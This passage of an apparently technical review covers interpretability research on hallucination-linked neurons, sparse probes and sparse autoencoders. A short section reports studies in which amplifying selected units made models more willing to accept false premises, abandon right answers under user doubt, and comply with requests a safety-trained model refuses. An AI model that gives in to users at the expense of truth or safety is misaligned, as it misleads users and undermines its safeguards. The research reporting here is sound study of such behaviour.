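An intervention can show whether later layers use the activations a probe reads, which the probe alone can't show. It changes the activations while the input stays the same, so any systematic difference in the output is an effect of the change. *H-Neurons* multiplied the activation of every selected unit by a factor *α* while the model was writing its response. At *α* = 0 the units are off, at 1 they behave normally, and at 3 they are three times as active. Because a single unit adds so little to its layer's output, multiplying its activation by *α* multiplies its contribution by almost exactly *α*.

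Suppression tests whether the model depends on the units' usual activity, with the rest of the model intact. Amplification tests whether more of that activity pushes the output in a particular direction. If the units promote a behaviour, suppressing them should reduce it and amplifying them should increase it. Finding both effects is more convincing than finding only one, because disturbing the model may well make it perform worse whether the units are suppressed or amplified.

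Changing any set of units may do some damage to the model's performance. To measure how much, the researcher repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen units, preferably from the same layers. The difference between the two results is the effect specific to the selected units, and the researcher should test that difference for significance. The random units should also contribute about as much as the selected ones in normal use, since tripling an activation that is almost always near zero changes very little.

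Even a well-controlled experiment on selected units does not show whether changing other units would have had the same effect. Suppose 300 of a model's 350,000 units make it more likely to answer, each adding 1 to a total when active, and the model outputs a made-up answer whenever the total exceeds 250. A probe has selected nine of the 300. On one obscure question, 245 of the 300 are active, including those nine, and the model outputs "I don't know". Tripling the activations of the nine adds 18 and raises the total to 263, so the model outputs a made-up answer. Nine units drawn at random from the whole model would almost certainly include none of the 300, so tripling their activations would change nothing. The experiment therefore passes its random control, even though tripling any other nine active units from the 300 would have had the same effect.

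On another question, 290 of the units are active. Switching off the selected nine leaves 281 active, and the model still invents an answer. Someone who tried only suppression on questions like this would conclude that the nine units play no part. But the lack of an effect may only mean that the remaining units were enough to produce the behaviour. When suppression does have an effect, it shows that the units contribute to the behaviour, but not that they are the only ones that do.

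A stricter control would change units that the probe left out but that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If this had the same effect, the selected units would not be special. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes this control for future work.

### The over-compliance experiments

*H-Neurons* varied *α* from 0 to 3 and ran four tests of how readily a model goes along with what it is given. The first asked questions with false premises, such as questions about cats' feathers. The second gave the model a passage of made-up information and asked questions about it. The third measured how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one after the user expressed doubt. The fourth used requests that a safety-trained model should refuse.

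Compliance generally rose with *α* in all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of *α* in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range. The curves were not always smooth, and Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubts more often at first and then less often as *α* grew. The researchers suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's activations outside their normal range.

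They concluded that the units encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, making up an answer instead of saying "I don't know" is another way of giving people what they asked for. The idea is plausible and connects behaviours that researchers usually study separately. But the study reports no control in which randomly chosen units were scaled, so some of the rise in compliance could come from disturbing the model. It also measured compliance, whereas the probe had selected the units for predicting false answers to factual questions. Applying the result to hallucination assumes that hallucination is a form of compliance, which is the hypothesis under test.

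*Week 2*, a March 2026 progress report on an independent replication, adds the control that was missing from the test with fabricated passages. In Gemma 3 4B, increasing the scaling factor *α* from 0 to 3 for 38 selected units raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 64.2 to 70.5 per cent, a slope of 2.09 points per unit of *α*. Eight random sets of 38 units had an average slope of 0.02, so general disturbance does not explain the effect in this model. The whole change came from 138 of the 1,000 questions; on the other 862, the model either always followed the passage or never did. Similarly, the nine units in the example above matter only when the total is close to the threshold.

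The replication gives less support to the individual units. The unit with the largest weight, 1.65 times the next largest, separated false from true answers only weakly on its own, with an area under the curve of 0.590, while another unit reached 0.703. A stronger penalty removed the top-weighted unit from the list, and the probe was still right 69.5 per cent of the time. A weaker penalty increased the number of positive units from 38 to 219 and moved the top-weighted unit from first place to fifth.

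The original study also examined when the units become predictive. It applied the probes trained on chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The probes still predicted false answers well above chance, which suggests that the signal dates from pre-training, when a model only learns to continue text. This is a little hard to reconcile with the idea of compliance, since a base model has not yet learned to serve a user. The researchers respond that training to predict the next word already rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. However, they scaled the units only in the chat models, so it is unknown whether the units would have the same effect in the base models.

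### Five diagnostics for a selected list

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, using TriviaQA, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and general questions from the web (NQ-Open). It replicated the prediction result, with areas under the curve for Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The datasets ranked in the same order for MedGemma. The study's margins cannot be compared directly with the original ones, although it reports that they are larger on TriviaQA and BioASQ. Its margins are areas under the curve minus 0.5, while the original margins were differences in accuracy between selected and random units.

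It also differed from the original in its methods. The researchers counted refusals as incorrect, so a question the model refused to answer ten times would be grouped with one for which it invented ten answers. They used a fixed penalty instead of tuning it, and kept every unit with a non-zero weight, so their lists could include units with negative weights, which predict true answers. The lists were much shorter, with four to ten units for Gemma compared with about 35 in the original.

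The study's main contribution is a set of five diagnostics for any list of units from a sparse probe. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B.

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Selected units that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected unit | More than about 30% | 19 of 22 units |
| Stability | Units in both of two refits, divided by units in either | Average below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
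| L1 against L2 | Selected units that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Random control | Model's accuracy with selected units off and with random units off | No difference | 0.472 and 0.482 |
| Other datasets | Units shared by lists from different datasets | None, or almost none | 0 to 4 units |

Statistical theory predicts the first three results when an L1 penalty selects from a group of correlated units. On TriviaQA, a stability of 0.47 means that two lists of ten would share about six units, even though the refits all resampled one dataset. Only one of the ten units on the TriviaQA list was also in the top ten under L2. The study acknowledges that its thresholds are rules of thumb, and it does not report how many unselected units have a partner above 0.7. If most do, the first diagnostic describes the whole model more than this particular list, though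 that would not make the list any more unique.

The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four units, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Two random lists of this length from 348,160 units would almost never share even one, so the overlap is not accidental. The probes transferred better than the lists. One trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ, although the lists for those datasets shared no units.

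However, in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found that probes transferred poorly between domains. They trained L1 probes on five models in six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average area under the curve was 0.783 when probes were tested in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested in another. When they refitted a probe with a different random seed, the overlap between the lists of selected neurons averaged 0.467, close to the figure for Gemma on TriviaQA. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

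The tasks may explain part of this. In finance the model had to label the sentiment of a sentence, and in code it had to say whether a function was vulnerable. A wrong label in either task is an error but hardly an invented fact. Some probes did much worse than chance in a new domain. In one model, for example, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. This could happen if the model's errors were mostly wrong yeses in one yes-or-no task and mostly wrong noes in the other, because a probe that had learned to recognise "yes" in the first task would be reliably wrong in the second. That explanation is simpler than the opposing mechanisms for which Vaddi and Vaddi see the result as evidence.

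### Does suppression reduce false answers?

Only the fourth diagnostic addresses causation, and its result is weaker than it first appears. Switching off nine selected units lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472, while switching off random units from the same layers lowered it to 0.482. Random units thus reproduced 0.014 of the 0.024 fall, and the remaining 0.010 amounts to five questions in 500. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports a significant effect "beyond random same-layer baselines", but its significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model and does not test the difference between selected and random units.

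For MedGemma on biomedical questions, suppressing the selected units lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, which was significant by the same test. Suppressing random units raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large in the other direction, so the drop of 0.009 is weak evidence about what the selected units do.

The direction of the change is also puzzling. If these units drive a model to answer when it should admit ignorance, switching them off ought to turn some false answers into refusals. That would leave accuracy unchanged, because the study scored both as incorrect. Accuracy can fall only if the model loses right answers. Perhaps the units encourage all answers, including true ones, which would fit a broad version of the over-compliance account. Or suppression may have made it harder for the model to recall facts. Counting refusals and false answers separately would help decide between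 these explanations. Amplification also lowered accuracy, to 0.490 in Gemma and 0.467 in MedGemma, which looks more like disturbance than like a control that works in both directions. Some of the units may also have negative weights, and switching those off should have the opposite effect. The researchers did not check whether suppression damaged the models' other abilities, and they name this check as the most important next step.

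Two other studies measured the effect on factual answers and found close to none. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected units in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Switching the units off changed the rate of false answers within a domain by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by 0.06. Neither change was significant. Scaling random units also had almost no effect. The researchers describe the selected units as diagnostic markers that are not sufficient for control. They also point out that the original effects were on compliance, so the units may affect compliance but not factual accuracy.

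Vankadaru and colleagues compared changing the selected units with changing random units, which the Gemma experiment had not done. Changing the selected units shifted the models' output by 0.012 on average, and changing random units shifted it by 0.008. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger interventions did not change the likelihood of right answers. After correction for multiple tests, targeted changes showed no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of those tests included fewer than 50 false answers and could have missed a moderate effect. The interventions were also confined to one layer, so they do not rule out control through units spread over many layers.

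The best evidence that these units affect a model's behavior comes from tests of how far it follows a misleading passage, and only one model had a proper control. The probe learned to predict false answers to factual questions, but the measured effects of changing the units on such answers are tiny or indistinguishable from those of changing random units. The example with 300 units shows how units can predict an behavior well but have little effect on it when changed. If hundreds of units carry the same signal, a probe needs only a few of them, but changing those few leaves the signal intact in the others.

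A clearly larger effect than that of changing random units also doesn't establish what the intervention has done. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) reports an attempt to improve a model's judgement of when to decline a question by removing features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features. Removing 200 selected features had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of removing random ones. But when the researchers checked the answers, they found that the model had started to make things up. On entities it knew, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 per cent and right answers had fallen from 8 per cent to none. Someone who looked only at the refusal rate could have mistaken this for an improvement.

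### Units for false citations

Citations allow a more precise test because each part of a reference can be checked separately. For *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models produce 108,000 references from memory, then checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) of each. Authors' names were wrong most often. Asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 40 per cent of the titles right but only 13 per cent of the author lists.

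They used a more careful procedure than the earlier studies to look for units in this model. For each field, they combined stability selection with an elastic net that put most of the penalty on the L1 term. They used 20 random halves of the data and a threshold of 0.6, and kept only units with positive weights. Out of 1,769,472 units, this left 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. With shuffled labels, no unit passed the threshold.

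Chen and colleagues also cite Meinshausen and Bühlmann's limit on the expected number of false selections, which they put well below one. At their threshold, the limit is below one only if a fit selects fewer than about 595 units on average. The limit also assumes that false units are interchangeable, which is doubtful for units as correlated as these.

The researchers then switched off the units for each field, or multiplied their activations by four, and had the model write new references. The table shows the percentage of references in which the targeted field was correct.

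| Field | Unchanged | Its units off | Random units off | Its units × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Suppression raised accuracy for titles and authors by just over six percentage points each. It made almost no difference for DOIs, slightly reduced accuracy for years, and reduced accuracy for venues as much as switching off random units did. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the two gains amount to six or seven references each and could easily be due to chance.

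Suppressing the selected units did better than suppressing random units on four fields and tied on the fifth, with a *p*-value of 0.062. The test leaves out the tie, and with four pairs the lowest possible *p*-value is 1 in 16, or 0.0625, so the result could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the differences were. Switching off a few random units also lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is odd because random units did almost nothing in the studies of question answering. The comparison with the unchanged model is therefore safer, and in that comparison only two fields improved.

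Amplification had larger effects, and accuracy fell in all five targeted fields. This supports a causal role for the units, but not one specific to a field. With the title units at four times their normal activity, the share of correct authors fell to zero and that of correct DOIs to 2.4 per cent, partly because the fields depend on each other: a reference with an invented title has no true authors. The output almost always kept its required format, so the model had not broken down completely, but activations four times their usual size are far outside its normal operating range.

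Part of the evidence for separate units comes from another set of probes, dense ones trained on the model's hidden states to detect errors in one field and then tested on the others. The area under the curve was between 0.812 and 0.922 within a field, but between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance, across fields. Transfer between fields was noticeably better in a second model, Mistral Small 24B, so the separation is not general. The probes also used activations from different tokens for each field, and the activations for a surname and a four-digit year differ in many ways unrelated to correctness.

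The interventions do not show such a clean separation even in Qwen. Switching off the title units raised the accuracy of years from 48.5 to 54.5 per cent. Switching off the year units raised the accuracy of authors from 17.5 to 23.2 per cent, nearly as much as switching off the author units did, and slightly lowered the accuracy of years.

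## Single units compared with learned features

A sparse probe on units can only use the axes those units define. If a concept lies at an angle to these axes, the probe either needs many units or relies on a few that partly match the concept. One remedy is to find better axes first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then fit the sparse probe to those.

### How a sparse autoencoder changes the axes

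A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list of numbers *a*, called latents, and rebuilds the vector from them:

*a* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*), and *ĥ* = *Da* + *c*.

In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ|.

Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent, so the autoencoder represents every activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its L1 penalty applies to the latents' activations, so few latents are active on any one passage, but different passages can activate different ones. A probe uses the same few units for every passage because its L1 penalty applies to the weights. A common variant of the autoencoder, Top-K, replaces the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest latent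 activations on each input.

In principle, this can undo superposition. In the toy network with three concepts in two units, an autoencoder with one latent along each of the three directions would miss concept 2 much less often than the best single unit does. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, base the general argument on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter list of mixtures. Recovery is possible under certain conditions, mainly that most numbers in the long list are zero. The argument also requires concepts to add up linearly in the activations. As early evidence that the sparse axes are easier to interpret, they cite an experiment on word vectors in which people tried to spot the word that did not belong with the others on an axis. People were right 57 per cent of the time with the original axes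 and 71 per cent with the sparse ones.

A *k*-sparse probe works on autoencoder latents as it does on units. Karvonen and colleagues take the *k* latents whose mean activations differ most between positive and negative examples and train a linear probe on them. Since the autoencoder learned its latents without labels, a high score at *k* = 1 means that one latent happens to match the concept closely. A dense probe on the original activations, rather than this score, measures how much information the network has about the concept.

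Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. All of those they tested on the language model Gemma-2-2B scored clearly above the 0.65 achieved by a probe on the same number of residual-stream coordinates. That baseline is weak because the axes of the residual stream are only partly meaningful. Feed-forward units just after the nonlinearity would have been a stronger one. The autoencoders' scores also fell within a narrow range, so they did little to distinguish good designs from bad ones.

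### Probes on latents against ordinary probes

A researcher can use any classifier to detect a concept, so the practical test is whether classifiers built on latents add anything to the ordinary ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this test on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines or happy tweets. They used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. From the activations at the last token, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1 logistic regression to them. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations, including L2 logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

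Kantamneni and colleagues tried every method and kept whichever did best on validation data, as a researcher might, once with latent probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a latent probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They had expected latents to help more when data were poor, since a probe with meaningful inputs should have less to learn. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. Latents brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

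An earlier study by other researchers had found a small advantage for latents. It used a single dataset and took each latent's highest value over the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest value, latent probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. They then gave the baselines the whole text as well, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and the latent probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of the apparent advantage had therefore come from comparing a method that used every token with methods that used only one.

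Latents are easier to inspect than a dense weight vector, and this led to some useful discoveries. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two with an area under the curve of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But the researchers could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary logistic regression over a large collection of text and looking at where its output was highest.

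One result does favour sparsity. The combined vote of three language models differed from the label for a quarter of 1,000 sentences from a standard collection labelled for grammaticality. On held-out sentences where the two differed, a probe on a single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did better than logistic regression on the activations. This may be because a probe with one input can hardly learn the labellers' mistakes. However, all three were about equally accurate overall, so the single-latent probe must have done worse on the sentences with good labels.

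A latent can also be narrower than its label even when its score is high. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an area under the curve of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the area under the curve fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder with more latents tends to split broad concepts into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for French, and a larger one separate latents for French law, French recipes and French dialogue. Each of these narrower latents would have high precision and low recall for the label "French", like the units for types of athlete in the union case. The number of latents a concept takes therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, even for the same network.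 Splitting affects simple concepts too. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, probed for properties such as positive sentiment, and their probes generally needed about ten latents before the results levelled off. With the basic ReLU design, results were still improving at 50 latents.

Absorption affects concepts that contain other concepts. Every pig is a mammal, so an ideal dictionary would activate both a mammal latent and a pig latent on a text about pigs. Suppose that mammals add a unit vector *m* to the activations and that pigs add a further unit vector *p*, at right angles to *m*. With a latent for each direction, a text about pigs activates both at strength 1, giving a penalty of 2*λ*. If the pig latent instead points along *m* + *p*, it can represent the text by itself with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41*λ*. Both arrangements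 reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower total loss, even though its mammal latent is off whenever the mammal is a pig. In a Top-K autoencoder, the same arrangement frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

A one-latent probe for "mammal" then has perfect precision but misses every pig. If pigs are rare in the test set, its score drops only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that is active on 95 per cent of such tokens and inactive on an apparently arbitrary 5 per cent. When they increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption became worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design, which learns coarse and fine latents together. In most designs, a larger dictionary therefore adds rare concepts but makes the latents for common ones somewhat less reliable.

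Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, doubt that absorption always involves a narrow concept taking over part of a broad one. In one of their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the latent that best fitted "starts with *s*" missed 682 such tokens. On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead, but it was also active on "estanding", which starts with *e*. In almost every case of absorption they found, neither latent's set of tokens contained the other's, and half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the letter in question. The *s* latent seemed to mean something like "*s* near the start". It may appear to have gaps only because the autoencoder divides up spelling differently from the people who wrote the labels, much as unit B in the two-unit code groups German with French.

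### When one latent is enough

The same work gives a geometric account of how many latents a concept needs. It treats a concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. For a ReLU latent, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the examples from everything else. If several latents must be active together, each can exclude different non-examples. This works whenever the smallest convex region around the examples contains no non-examples. (For infinite sets, the theorem also excludes non-examples that come arbitrarily close to that region.)

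Suppose Italian passages lie at −1 on a line, French ones at 0 and Spanish ones at 1. No single boundary isolates French. A latent that is active above −0.5 covers French and Spanish, and one that is active below 0.5 covers French and Italian. If the languages are equally common, each latent has an F1 of 0.67 for French, and the rule "both active" has an F1 of 1. No rule that requires such latents to be active together can pick out "Italian or Spanish", because French lies between them. A sparse probe could, by adding a latent for Italian to one for Spanish.

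Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on photographs from ten classes. An image model turned each photograph into 768 numbers, and their autoencoder converted these into 16 times as many latents. They ranked the latents by F1 for each class and required the top few to be active together. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents together reached 0.768. For one-star reviews in a text dataset, using three latents together raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590.

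The five latents for "tench" are better evidence about the dictionary than about how the image model represents the class. The researchers chose tench because it was the easiest of the ten classes for a linear classifier to separate from the rest. A single flat boundary comes close to isolating it, but the autoencoder had not learned that boundary.

The number of latents that best matches a concept also depends on the autoencoder's design. Of 15 concepts (the ten image classes and five star ratings), 13 got their best ReLU score from several latents, but 12 got their best score overall from a single Top-K latent. Whether a Top-K latent is active depends on how many other latents have higher values, so the region where it is active can have many boundaries. A concept that seems to need only one latent may therefore depend on the values of many.

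### Finding a concept and changing it separately

Most tests examine one concept at a time, so they cannot show whether a latent for one concept also affects others. Mueller and colleagues generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). In the training data, they varied the correlation between two concept values from 0 to 1, for instance by adding more positive sentences about science. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test data, so a method that had confused science with positive sentiment would do worse there.

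Researchers trained autoencoders and dense probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured how well each method identified a concept by correlating the concept's labels with the best single latent or with the probe's output. The dense probes did much better than the latents until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. The probes' results held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. One autoencoder design, which learns from differences between pairs of activation vectors, was less accurate than the probes but did not get worse even at a correlation of 1. Each concept was spread over several latents, but each latent was generally informative about only one of the four concepts, so by these measures the autoencoders had separated the concepts well.

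The researchers then set the best latent for each concept value to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. They defined selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models, autoencoders and training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended one.

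When the researchers changed two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so each latent must have affected several concepts by itself, not through interference with the other. Selecting latents by their estimated effect on the output gave larger changes but slightly lower selectivity. Activations five times the normal maximum are unnatural, and smaller changes might have been more selective. Even so, a latent that correlates with only one concept can influence several.

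The study also compared two ways of choosing inputs for a *k*-sparse probe in Pythia-70M. Choosing them by their weights in an L1 logistic regression worked better for small *k*, but difference in means became better at some *k* between five and ten. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported the opposite order. The two studies used different models, concepts and scores, so neither result can be assumed to hold generally.

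### The case for single units

Autoencoders take extra training, reconstruct the activations imperfectly, and split and absorb concepts. These drawbacks would be worth accepting if the original units were a much worse set of axes. The strongest argument for single units is that they are not much worse for explaining a particular output.

Arora and colleagues compared units and latents in Llama 3.1 8B on agreement between subject and verb. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let *m* be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. In outline, the researchers estimated the effect of unit *j* as

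(*h*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ′) × ∂*m*/∂*h*ⱼ,

where *h*ⱼ′ is the unit's activation on the same text with the subject's number changed, here "The parent". The first factor is how much the unit responds to the change of subject. The second is how much the output responds to the unit. A unit ranks high only if both are large.

They kept the top-ranked units, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, and that this preference falls to 0 when every unit is replaced with its average and to 4 when only the selected units are kept. The selection then has a faithfulness of 0.8. About 100 of the model's 459,000 feed-forward units were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness was nearly perfect, and replacing only those units with their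 averages almost eliminated the preference.

Sets of autoencoder latents were no smaller than sets of units for the same performance. But when the researchers calculated the gradient with an older, noisier method, units were somewhat less sparse than latents.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 units with large estimated effects, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Intervening on a single unit from the "say a capital" group could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These interventions are good evidence that the units matter, but the division into groups is weaker evidence because it leaves out 234 of the 257 units.

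In these experiments the researchers chose the behaviour first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, let the groups emerge from ten million prompts to the same model. For each prompt they found the five units in every layer with the largest estimated effect on the predicted next token. They linked units that appeared together more often than chance would explain and divided the resulting graph into communities of up to 128 units. On new prompts, a community passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially and if keeping it preserved the prediction when they removed the other feed-forward units in the same layers. (They always kept a few units that matter for a large share of all prompts.)

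One community consists of six units in six layers and makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The table shows the results for 8,000 prompts ending in "an". KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities have shifted, and zero means no change.

| Units removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community units | 4.99 |
| Six random units | Close to 0 |
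| All except four always-important units | 3.15 |
| All except those four and the six community units | 0.053 |

Of the 86,016 feed-forward units in the six layers, ten accounted for nearly all of the units' effect on these predictions. The random control and the test that kept only the selected units make this much stronger evidence than any probe's accuracy score.

It is less clear how much of the model works this way. A community passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. An automatic classifier labelled 42 per cent of the communities as completing common phrases, 20 per cent as suppressing particular tokens and 9 per cent as related to a topic, such as football. The topic communities account for only 3 per cent of the prompts explained. The method examines only the last token of each prompt and can miss communities,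 so the true share of prompts could be higher than 10.3 per cent. Still, the best examples are narrow and frequent choices about the next token, and a broad property such as positive sentiment could well be encoded differently.

### Ranking by effect when the code is distributed

Ranking units by their effect on an output avoids one serious weakness of sparse probes. A unit that merely predicts the label, such as one for accented letters, gets a low score if changing it would not affect what the model writes. However, Arora and colleagues looked for units that help the model choose between "is" and "are", so their ranking could also give low scores to units that encode whether the subject is plural but don't affect that choice. A probe would rightly count those units as informative.

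The results do not conflict with distributed coding, because a code can be both sparse and distributed. A hundred units are a tiny fraction of 459,000, but that is still many units for one two-way distinction. The experiments also did not establish that those units do nothing else. Every unit in a small circuit for one task could also take part in many others, just as each of the three "social security" units responds to many other phrases.

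Redundancy also complicates rankings by effect. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the "an" community had passed and tested all 64 combinations of its six units, with the other feed-forward units in those layers removed. The layer 14 unit was the most effective by itself, reducing the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, and adding the layer 5 unit reduced it to 0.07. Yet removing any one of the six, even the layer 14 unit, hardly changed the prediction, so someone who removed units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing the layer 14 and layer 5 units together raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

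Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Hinton and colleagues' word network tolerated the loss of a unit in much the same way. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Only tests on combinations of units can distinguish these cases, and a circuit of 100 units has about 10³⁰ combinations.

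Units interact, so those with the largest individual effects do not always form the best set. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of units that make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into French, without instructions or examples. They worked with the outputs of attention heads rather than feed-forward units. Without intervention, average accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.28, depending on the model and type of task. Changing the 64 units with the largest estimated individual effects, all by the same factor, raised it to between 0.53 and 0.74. Repeatedly revising both the choice of units and the size of each change, taking the other changes into account, raised it to between 0.86 and 0.98.

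A set of units that controls a behaviour this well may not be where the network encodes it. With 64 or more units, the method also worked when the researchers confined it to a single layer, so quite different sets can produce the same behaviour. No nonlinearity acts separately on the coordinates of an attention head's output, so, as in the residual stream, a rotation inside the head would leave the network's computation unchanged. Small sets can therefore be effective even along axes that have no special meaning.

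Concepts also shared many of their selected units. Ernst and colleagues steered a larger model's writing towards 150 concepts, using a set of 256 units for each. Eighty-one units appeared in more than 80 per cent of the sets, so they made up at least a quarter of an average set. Sets for related concepts tended to overlap more, as the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas do in a distributed code.
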